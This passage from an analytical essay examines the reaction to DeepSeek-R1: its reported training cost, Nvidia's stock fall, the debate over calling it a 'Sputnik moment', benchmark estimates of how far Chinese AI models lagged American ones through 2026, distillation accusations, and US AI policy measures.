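The revised R1 paper later gave a separate figure of $294,000 for turning V3's base model into R1, on the same assumption about rent.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
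| V3: final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Even this total is incomplete. DeepSeek first tested its method on a smaller model with older chips, and the table does not count that work. V3's final training stage also used outputs from an early R1-series model. The 5,000 hours listed for that stage are far too few to include training the early model, since R1-Zero alone took 101,000.

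Some people suspected that DeepSeek was lying about its costs or its chips. On 24 January Neal Khosla, an American entrepreneur, wrote on X that the company was "faking the cost" so that it could charge low prices and make American AI unprofitable. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Rush Doshi described a camp of "downplayers" who thought DeepSeek had relied on a covert supply of chips.

Later work gives little support to the charge that the training cost was fake. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's published design and predicted about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million was lower than DeepSeek's, mostly because it assumed a lower price per hour. The calculation can't prove that DeepSeek told the truth about the amount of training data, but it shows that the reported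 hours can be explained without a secret breakthrough or a secret cluster.

The training run was therefore probably cheap. Roberts compared the $5.6 million with an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model of similar ability. GPT-4o was about seven months older, so ordinary progress may explain part of the difference. But a newcomer with $5.6 million could not have built R1, because it would have lacked the staff, the chips and the results of earlier experiments.

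### Nvidia's fall

By 27 January DeepSeek's free app topped the download chart in Apple's App Store. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion that day, or 17% of its value, which was the largest one-day loss ever recorded for a company, and US stocks lost about $1 trillion in total, according to Nolan, in *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

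The cost figure was a month old and R1 had been out for a week, so new technical information can hardly explain the timing of the fall. The app's sudden popularity probably drew investors' attention to facts that specialists already knew. The fall was poor evidence that the United States was behind in AI, because it reflected lower expectations of one company's profits, and cheaper training would have helped American AI companies as well as Chinese ones.

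Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that investors were wrong even about chips, because when a resource becomes more efficient to use, people often find so many new uses for it that total consumption rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century observation about coal. Nvidia made the related point that answering users' questions takes large numbers of its chips. Both companies had billions of dollars at stake in continued demand, but several commentators who did not sell chips made the same argument.

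### Who used the label and what they wanted

Andreessen's post made no recommendations, but five days later Alex Rampell, writing for Andreessen Horowitz, argued that the United States should embrace open-source AI and keep regulation light. He thought the Biden administration had been wrong to treat open models as a security threat, since a Chinese company had now released one that Americans wanted to copy. The firm invests in start-ups, and those that build products on other companies' models would benefit from free models and few rules. Still, restricting American open models to keep their abilities from China makes less sense once China has comparable models of its own, though this does not support Rampell's call for light regulation of AI in general.

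Schumer called for legislation and investment but did not name a bill or an amount. The news made his work on AI in the previous Congress look farsighted. He also offered to work with Republicans, who now controlled the Senate, which suggests that he wanted more than a campaign issue.

On the day of the market fall, Trump told a meeting of House Republicans that American industries should be "laser-focused" on competing to win. He also said he hoped they could find the same cheap method instead of "spending billions and billions", which seemed inconsistent with his backing of the $500 billion Stargate plan a week earlier. As a new president, he had good reason to sound calm while stocks were falling. But he was right that a cheaper way to train models would be good news for Americans if they could use it too, and DeepSeek had published much of its method.

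OpenAI and Meta treated DeepSeek as a competitor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 "impressive" and promised to bring forward some releases, while Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built the model. Nvidia praised R1 and stressed that DeepSeek's computing had complied with the export controls. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, since tighter controls would reduce its sales in China.

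American officials had received some warning. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI had told senior officials, including members of the National Security Council, that the company believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, about four months before R1, so the estimate was roughly right for reasoning models. R1 still surprised officials, perhaps because of its apparently low cost. Similarly, in 1957 the government had expected a Soviet satellite but misjudged how people would react.

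The label also fitted existing American fears of losing an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces these fears to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. A top American general had also already called a Chinese hypersonic missile test "very close" to a Sputnik moment, as Osmonbekov (2026) recalled in Fortune.

### The argument over the comparison

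The columnist Fareed Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, called the episode "in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik". Sputnik had come from one government program, and few people in 1957 thought the Soviet economy as a whole was technologically ahead. DeepSeek was a private company that had done well at low cost in what Zakaria considered the most important technology of the future, despite years of American efforts to stop China from catching up. He admitted that nobody knew exactly what R1 had cost, how much it depended on American models or whether the Chinese government had helped. *DeepSeek Breakthrough*, a newsletter summary of the column, adds that he questioned whether the United States could hold back Chinese AI by blocking its access to chips.

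Rampell thought the comparison "probably understates" the event, mainly because of how AI differs from rockets. Building another rocket takes a year, he wrote, while software can reach billions of people at once. He also expected AI to become part of almost every kind of work, and thought whoever controlled a model could influence what people believed about history and politics.

Both men had good reasons for thinking that AI matters more than satellites did. Those reasons explain why falling behind would be serious, but they do not show that the United States had fallen behind. Rampell's point about software is even a reason for less alarm. Americans could not copy the Soviet rocket in 1957, but they could download R1 on the day it came out, and Rampell himself called it a gift to them.

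Roberts found "few meaningful parallels" between the two events. He defined a Sputnik moment as one in which a rival surpasses the United States, which R1 had not done. Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could combine the rest with far more computing power. DeepSeek had also bought its H800s before October 2023, when the United States banned their sale to China, so R1 was not a fair test of the tightened controls. This is a strong reply to articles such as The Diplomat (2025), which had concluded that export controls "no longer have a stranglehold on AI progress". The older controls had, however, failed to stop a company with H800s.

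Roberts thinks a real Sputnik moment might still come. Chinese companies could put cheap models to better use across the economy, or Chinese scientists could succeed with a different approach, such as AI modelled on the brain, while American companies spent everything on larger models. The first would happen gradually, without a single shocking event, so it would be a Sputnik moment only in a loose sense.

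Yasir Atalan also rejected the Sputnik label in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Soviet Union had built Sputnik largely without American help, but DeepSeek used American chips and drew on published American research. Atalan also saw AI as a continuous contest in which each side builds on the other's advances, so one release could not settle it. But he still supported much of the mobilization that usually goes with the label, warning that the next Chinese breakthrough could be a Sputnik moment unless the United States invested more in AI infrastructure, encouraged open models and overhauled its export controls.

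Atalan also thought the government had probably orchestrated the announcements by three other Chinese labs, at about the same time as DeepSeek's, of models that they said matched o1. His only evidence was that the announcements came shortly before the Lunar New Year, but companies that wanted to finish work before a long holiday would also have made announcements then.

Malik thought R1's importance was economic. He wrote that it was no technical advance on existing models, but it matched them at a fraction of the cost and so threatened the idea that only a few rich companies could build AI. He suspected that if an American university had made R1, people would have celebrated it without the "global tumult". He seems right about the tone of the reaction, although caring which country makes a powerful technology need not be neurotic.

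Malik was less convincing about the technology. R1-Zero showed in public that trial and error could teach a model to reason, while OpenAI was keeping its own method secret. He also called DeepSeek's chatbot as capable as the other leading ones, but the figures he quoted from NewsGuard, which rates news websites, suggest it was worse on news. DeepSeek made false claims in 30% of its responses and gave no answer in 53%, compared with 40% and 22% for ten leading chatbots. Only 17% of DeepSeek's responses gave an answer without false claims, compared with 38% for the others.

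Other critics questioned what Americans had learned from DeepSeek. The Internet Governance Project (2025) objected to the phrase "wake-up call" because it thought Washington was ignoring the warning and repeating policies that had failed. *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, made almost the opposite complaint to critics who feared an overreaction. It argued that the United States had answered Sputnik by funding science and attracting foreign talent, but was answering DeepSeek with "anxiety and retreat", including proposed cuts to research budgets.

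### What officials and the public made of DeepSeek

Liu and Widder looked at how this talk developed over the following months. They compared US government documents, articles from the website of the Chinese state agency Xinhua, and discussions on Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They asked how each source connected physical things, such as chips, data centers and files of model weights, to political stories about national sovereignty, scale and openness.

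American and Chinese commentators interpreted R1's training on an Nvidia chip in different ways. A House committee, like other American officials, saw evidence that export controls were leaking. It accused Nvidia of designing chips to skirt the controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua saw a failed American attempt to "strangle" Chinese industry. Reddit users mostly discussed Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

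Liu and Widder found that neither government gave up the belief that better AI requires ever more computing power, although R1 could have weakened that belief. American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more important to build data centers and power supplies quickly. Officials could thus have used either an efficient or an inefficient model to justify the same spending, which suggests that R1 did not determine their conclusion.

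The study gives good evidence that people interpreted R1 to fit what they already believed. It is weaker evidence of public opinion in either country, because Reddit and Zhihu attract technology enthusiasts and a dominant theme can hide a large minority. Liu and Widder also go beyond their evidence when they deny that the race is a fact the commentary describes. Texts can show how people use a claim, but finding out whether Chinese models were months or years behind requires measurement. Similarly, the Air Force's interest in a missile gap in 1960 did not settle how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

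### The phrase in Chinese state media

Chinese state media wanted the prestige of the comparison without having China cast as the Soviet Union. On 9 February 2025 the state broadcaster published CGTN's *Is DeepSeek America's 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025), in which Angela Li of the LSE China Development Forum said the Chinese and American economies depended on each other too much for such a simple comparison. Three days later China Daily (2025) reported a response about the phrase from DeepSeek's own model. The response included warnings against "label-based narratives", excessive praise and attempts to talk China down. The newspaper conceded that this was not the company's official view.

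Other coverage was more triumphant. On 14 February Xinhua called R1 an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead. Another China Daily article called it a morale booster and said attempts to contain China would be futile. China had an obvious interest in persuading Americans that the chip controls were useless. That claim was also hard to reconcile with what DeepSeek's founder had said. According to RUSI, he had named access to chips as the company's biggest challenge.

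Some Chinese writers preferred to contrast economic systems. In a commentary translated in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, the editors of the *Beijing Cultural Review* distinguished DeepSeek's "human-centered" path from one driven by American technology investors.

By 2026 Chinese state media were using the phrase "DeepSeek moment" for any cheap and impressive Chinese advance. In July People's Daily Online argued that this phrase was better because "Sputnik moment" turns a technical achievement into a reason for confrontation between blocs. China, it said, develops technology for everyone's benefit and has no wish to "outcompete rival powers". The objection is reasonable, since people did use "Sputnik moment" to call for mobilization. But the article's opening list of China's landmark breakthroughs includes hypersonic systems.

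## How far behind was Chinese AI? Measurements from 2025 and 2026

American analysts eventually settled the missile gap debate by counting Soviet launchers in satellite photographs. AI has nothing as easy to count, so analysts estimate a capability lag, the time between one country's best model reaching a level of performance and the other's reaching it. Estimates of the Chinese lag since 2025 range from about one month to more than a year, mostly because analysts used different tests and start dates.

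### Estimates in early 2025

The shortest estimate came from R1's own test scores, which were roughly level with those of the o1 version that OpenAI had released on 17 December 2024, about five weeks before R1. OpenAI's private estimate of a four-to-six-month lead applied to all its competitors, including American ones.

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models and competes with DeepSeek. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he wrote that DeepSeek had produced a model close in performance to American ones seven to ten months older. He was comparing V3, the model on which R1 was built, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He measured the gap from when the companies trained the two models, not when they released them, and relied partly on Anthropic's internal tests, which outsiders could not repeat.

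Amodei accepted that R1's results were similar to o1's, but he did not expect this to last. Training a model to reason by trial and error was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and several companies could afford that. He thought the richest companies would regain their advantage once they were spending hundreds of millions of dollars. He also considered V3's low cost roughly normal, since he guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold each year.

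Amodei was arguing for tighter export controls, and a lag of seven to ten months suited that argument. It made China close enough to be dangerous but far enough behind for the controls to look useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later scored V3 between the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By release date, that put V3 two to six months behind. Amodei's figure was probably somewhat high, although his use of training dates explains part of the difference.

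### Tests of later models

Epoch's scores come from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The independent analyst scaling01 (2026) explains the method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Epoch assumes that each AI model has a single level of ability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. It then finds the values that best predict the models' actual scores. This lets Epoch compare models that have not all been tested on the same benchmarks.

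With data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The table uses Epoch's scores to give a shorter and a longer lag for each Chinese model. The shorter lag counts from the first record-setting American model that scored higher, and the longer one from the last record-setting American model that scored lower.

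| Chinese model | Release | Score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 to 7.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | 8.5 to 10.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 to 6.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | 6.9 to 8.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
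| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August 2026 | 156.4 | 4.9 to 5.8 |

R1 came closer to the American frontier than any later model in the table. DeepSeek then fell behind, and by 2026 other companies made the best Chinese models.

The US government began its own tests of DeepSeek's models in 2025. That September, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, but were helping to spread Chinese AI quickly around the world. Two months later, CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

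The estimated gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models depended heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as capable as American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) found it similar to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, two of which used non-public tasks.

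| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Translating programs into other languages (PortBench, unpublished) | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, mostly unpublished) | 46% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

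V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, on well-known tests of mathematics and science but did far worse on unpublished ones. Companies may have tuned their models to the well-known tests, or those tests may now be too easy to separate strong models. To combine the results, CAISI used a formula in which a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)). On its scale, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 13 times V4's. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 had an even chance.

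CAISI is part of a government that wants the United States to stay ahead, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. Epoch's scores also imply an even longer lag for V4 than CAISI reported.

The same thing happened with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai ranked the model's coding ability between that of two Claude models, both no more than about two months old. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the model was similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability, and to a four-month-old Claude model in hacking ability. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 80% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

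In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2 and V4 were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older. In a longer exercise, a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had fewer of these long exercises and treated them as weaker evidence, but they suggest that Chinese models have more trouble with long sequences of steps.

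The British and American governments tested Kimi K3 together within a week of its release. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 exercises on a web browser's code, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so in about 20. K3 was clearly better at hacking than earlier Chinese models but still well behind the best American ones.

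### Turning a score into months

Kimi K3 shows how the lag is calculated. It scored 157.33 on Epoch's index, between two OpenAI models that set records earlier in 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex (156.22 on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55 on 5 March). K3's score is 1.11 points above the lower record, or 48% of the 2.33-point gap between the two. If American progress was steady over those 28 days, the frontier reached K3's level after 13 days, on 18 February. Moonshot released K3 148 days later, a lag of 4.9 months.

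The evidence is too imprecise to support that decimal. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Repeating the calculation with those two scores gives lags of 7.3 and 3.8 months, before allowing for any error in the American scores.

Another method converts the gap in scores into time, using the average rate of progress. When K3 came out, the highest American score was 162.48, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. K3 scored 5.15 points lower, which is about 4.4 months of progress at Epoch's estimated rate of 14 points a year. Fable 5 was already five weeks old, so by this method K3 was about 5.6 months behind.

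The average rate of 14 points a year can mislead. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones since January, with an average gap of eight points. At the average rate, eight points would be about seven months. Faster progress at the frontier helps explain the difference. The American record rose by more than 11 points between October 2025 and April 2026, or about 21 points a year. When the leader speeds up, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows.

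K3 looks much closer on a different index. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, and scaling01 calculated from the firm's index that it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Tests of AI agents and fairly short programming tasks make up 58% of that index. They are useful for choosing a model for everyday work but are poor evidence of general parity. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind an American model seven months older. Moonshot reported that K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks, but its list included nothing on hacking and little serious mathematics.

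Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index and ranked eighth among 181 comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*. That confirms a strong Chinese position on everyday tasks, but the objection to using the index as a measure of general ability still applies.

#### Unreleased models

All these lags are differences between release dates, and American companies often delay releasing their best models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. If so, comparing public models understates how far behind the Chinese companies are.

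Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company announced it only on 7 April, for limited use. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model derived from Mythos, came out on 9 June, three and a half months after staff got Mythos. If American companies usually waited that long and Chinese companies released their models at once, K3's five-month lag would really be more than eight months. But the delay may have been unusually long, because Mythos's hacking ability gave Anthropic an extra reason to wait.

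People planning ahead may care more about how long China will take to match today's best American model. scaling01 extended the trends on Epoch's index and estimated that a Chinese model would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. The estimate used a preliminary score for K3 almost two points lower than Epoch's later one, so 11 months is probably a little too long.

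#### Computing power

China looks years behind in the computing power used to train its models. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 calculations. Its more speculative estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released two and a half years later in September 2025, is 1.5 × 10^25. R1 used about a fifth as much computing power as GPT-4.

But R1 scored about 13 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index. Better methods can replace a great deal of computing power, so the size of a training run is a poor guide to the model's quality. Chips matter more for how many copies of a model a country can run and how many experiments its researchers can try. Even in total chips, Amodei thought DeepSeek was within a factor of two or three of the major American companies in January 2025, though he expected the difference to grow.

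### Distillation

Some of the Chinese progress may have come from training on the answers of American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios. Distillation from Opus 4.8 is hard to believe because Anthropic released that model only 19 days before GLM-5.2 came out, though Z.ai could have used it for some late training.

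On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). American companies also distill their own models, but the dispute is about copying a competitor's model against its terms of use. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

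Nobody has shown publicly how much distillation helped. According to scaling01, the leading Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. Distillation could explain this, but so could tuning models to the tests, or the fact that it is easier to catch up than to lead.

If distillation taught a model mainly to do well on popular tests, its scores would understate the true lag. A White House memorandum of April 2026 argued that distilled models only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. V4's and GLM-5.2's weak results on PortBench fit this view, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. But *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, outperformed it on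 a private test of finding and exploiting real security flaws, one of which allowed account takeovers at a major American bank.

The origin of an ability matters a great deal for predicting whether China could take the lead, even though it makes no difference to someone defending a bank. A company cannot copy a model that does not exist yet. If distillation explains most of the recent progress, Chinese companies could stay a few months behind for years without passing the leader, and would fall further back if American companies managed to cut off access to their models.

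### Which early claims were wrong

Claims in January 2025 that China had caught up, or was ahead, as Xinhua said, were exaggerated. R1 nearly matched o1 on the kinds of problem where trial-and-error training works best. By November 2025 the best Chinese model was about seven months behind on Epoch's index, much as Amodei had predicted. Every model that set a record on the index up to the summer of 2026 was American.

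But many people had underrated China before R1. In June 2024 the best Chinese model on Epoch's list was only about level with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which was almost 15 months older. Seven months later, R1 was at most about four months behind. Schumer's remark that China was catching up therefore fairly described the previous half-year. Those who dismissed R1 as the product of hidden chips would also have had trouble predicting what followed. Between R1 and Kimi K3, the best Chinese score rose by 17.6 points and the American record by 19.8, so Chinese companies lost a little ground but almost kept pace with very rapid progress.

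GLM-5.2 prompted more exaggeration about Chinese AI. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, had said the United States was clearly ahead but now described the two countries as close to parity, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Model GLM-5.2 Poses Challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The article is not very reliable, since it lists two Chinese models as American. If it reports Sacks correctly, he gave too much weight to the model's best rankings, because CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall.

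### What outsiders can check

Americans can measure a Chinese model quickly and well once its weights are published. CAISI published its evaluation of V4 on 1 May 2026, a week after the model's release. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so Z.ai could not have supplied a specially prepared version. Other laboratories can repeat the work and dispute the choice of tests.

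The best Chinese models are not always open at release, however. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights about 11 days after releasing the model. The first government test had to use a hosted version, which limited the testers to a selection of hacking tests. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as an online service. Outsiders can still test such a model, but the company can change or withdraw it.

As with R1, published weights do not show how much training cost or which models a company is holding back. Interconnects' account of quick releases suggests that Chinese companies have few models in reserve, but that could change without any visible sign. American officials know more about American companies' models. For instance, CAISI tested Mythos Preview with some of its safeguards switched off.

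Chip stockpiles are even harder to measure. Amodei repeated a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, but warned that it might be wrong. The report included some chips that the export controls had always banned, which contradicted Nvidia's assurances. Testing R1 could not settle this disagreement or show what the Chinese government intended to do with such models.

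Amodei argued that a country could hide $1 billion of chip purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically hard to smuggle. If he is right, the absence of any sign of a much larger Chinese project is evidence against one, though much weaker evidence if the project used chips made in China.

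## Public spending and regulation after DeepSeek-R1

The alarm over R1 began on Sunday 26 January 2025 and reached Washington the next day. Federal measures from earlier that month cannot have been responses to it, although politicians later linked some of them to R1. It is harder to tell whether later measures were responses, because officials usually cited a general race with China and seldom named DeepSeek.

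| Date | Measure | Did officials cite DeepSeek? | Was it already planned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A congressional commission proposes a "Manhattan Project-like" AI program | No | It came two months before R1 |
| 13 January 2025 | Biden's "diffusion rule" extends export controls on chips to most of the world | No | It came a week before R1 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump repeals Biden's order on AI | Only a week later | Yes, as a campaign promise |
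| 21 January 2025 | Trump announces Stargate | No | Yes |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump orders an AI action plan within 180 days | No | It followed from the repeal |
| 31 January 2025 | Texas bans DeepSeek from state employees' devices | Yes | No, but Texas had treated TikTok the same way |
| 22 May 2025 | The House passes a ten-year ban on state AI rules | They mostly cited China | Companies had used the argument in 2024 |
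| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan | It cited a race | Yes, since 23 January |
| 24 November 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission | He cited a race | It resembles the 2024 proposal |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | He cited global dominance | It followed failures in Congress |
| 15 January 2026 | The Commerce Department eases sales of H200-class chips to China | Not as the reason | No |
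| 2 June 2026 | Trump orders voluntary testing of frontier models | Not as the reason | No |
| 19 November 2026 | A rule against renting restricted chips abroad takes effect | Not as the reason | The House had passed a bill on the subject |

### Decisions made before the alarm

The most ambitious proposal, for a crash program, came before R1 and without a Chinese breakthrough to prompt it. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies and the highest priority in military procurement.

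The Biden administration also acted on its fear of China when it issued the diffusion rule on 13 January, a week before R1's release. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), the rule expanded the controls on advanced chips and added new ones on closed AI models. It would have limited how many advanced American chips most countries could buy, partly to stop the chips from reaching China through other countries.

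Trump repealed Biden's 2023 AI order within hours of taking office on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1. The date was a coincidence. The Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* points out that he was keeping a campaign promise. The next day he announced Stargate, which was privately funded, although he offered to use emergency powers to speed up construction of power plants for data centers.

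The order of 23 January, which set out what would replace Biden's policy, aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to DeepLearning.AI's *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy*. It required agencies to suspend or drop any of Biden's AI policies that might hinder that goal, and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan, as Roll Call (2025) reported.

Some of the people who called for mobilization after R1 had already called for it before. On the day Trump announced Stargate, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page *Washington Post* advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War." The following weekend he called R1 a wake-up call that "doesn't change the strategy." He wanted the United States to race faster and tighten its chip controls.

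### How David Sacks used R1

On 27 January, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that R1 showed Trump had been right to repeal Biden's executive order, which "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." He added, "Obviously not." Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* printed the post. Sacks was using R1 to justify a decision Trump had made a week before the alarm over it.

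The argument was weak. The main requirement for companies in Biden's order, to report their safety tests to the government, applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, almost five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The order could have affected plans for larger models, but it can hardly have held back the models R1 had matched. American companies had also kept their lead during the 15 months the order was in force.

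Sacks was also wrong about China. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Chinese developers had to register their public chatbots with the government and pass a security assessment. Much of this regulation concerned political censorship, so Sacks could have argued that China did not impose the same rules as Biden, but DeepSeek's success did not come from a lack of regulation.

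The day after his post, Sacks said the United States led by three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. This was a reasonable estimate, and it shows that he could use R1 to argue for fewer rules without believing that China was ahead.

Trump sounded less worried. When a reporter asked him whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, he said no and called the falling cost of AI "a very good development", according to the Internet Governance Project.

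State governments reacted to DeepSeek more directly. On 31 January 2025 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred its app from government devices, and New York did the same ten days later. Both states cited data security. The app's sudden popularity clearly caused these bans, but they were small measures and had little to do with the American lead in AI.

### The Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, with the tagline "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. The deadline set in January had expired the day before, which is enough to explain the date. The administration wrote in the opening line that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and a few lines later that the United States must win "just like we won the space race." It proposed removing regulations, speeding up data-center construction, discouraging state AI laws and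 buying more AI for the government.

R1 may have influenced the plan's contents more than its existence. OpenAI told the officials drafting it that DeepSeek showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. The plan encouraged open-weight models, partly so that American ones would become the world's standard, and directed the Commerce Department to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek followed that September. But in July 2024 the department had already advised against restricting open-weight models, so the plan's support for them was not entirely new.

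The plan also called for research into how AI models work and how to control them, and for testing frontier models for national security risks. These safety measures were mostly research programs and placed few new duties on companies.

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. He told the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, so that researchers could train AI models and use them to run experiments. The department had 270 days to show that the system could work on at least one scientific problem. Trump called the effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

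The commission's proposal from a year earlier sounded similar, but the commission wanted Congress to pay for a race to AGI, while the Genesis Mission was meant to apply AI to science. An executive order cannot provide new money, so the mission depended on what Congress had approved or would approve. Trump mentioned a race for technological dominance in the order but did not cite R1, which was ten months old. R1 may have contributed to the mission by strengthening the general mood, but nothing in the order or its timing shows that Trump would not have launched it without R1.

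### State safety laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. But on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, and in December an attempt to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill failed.

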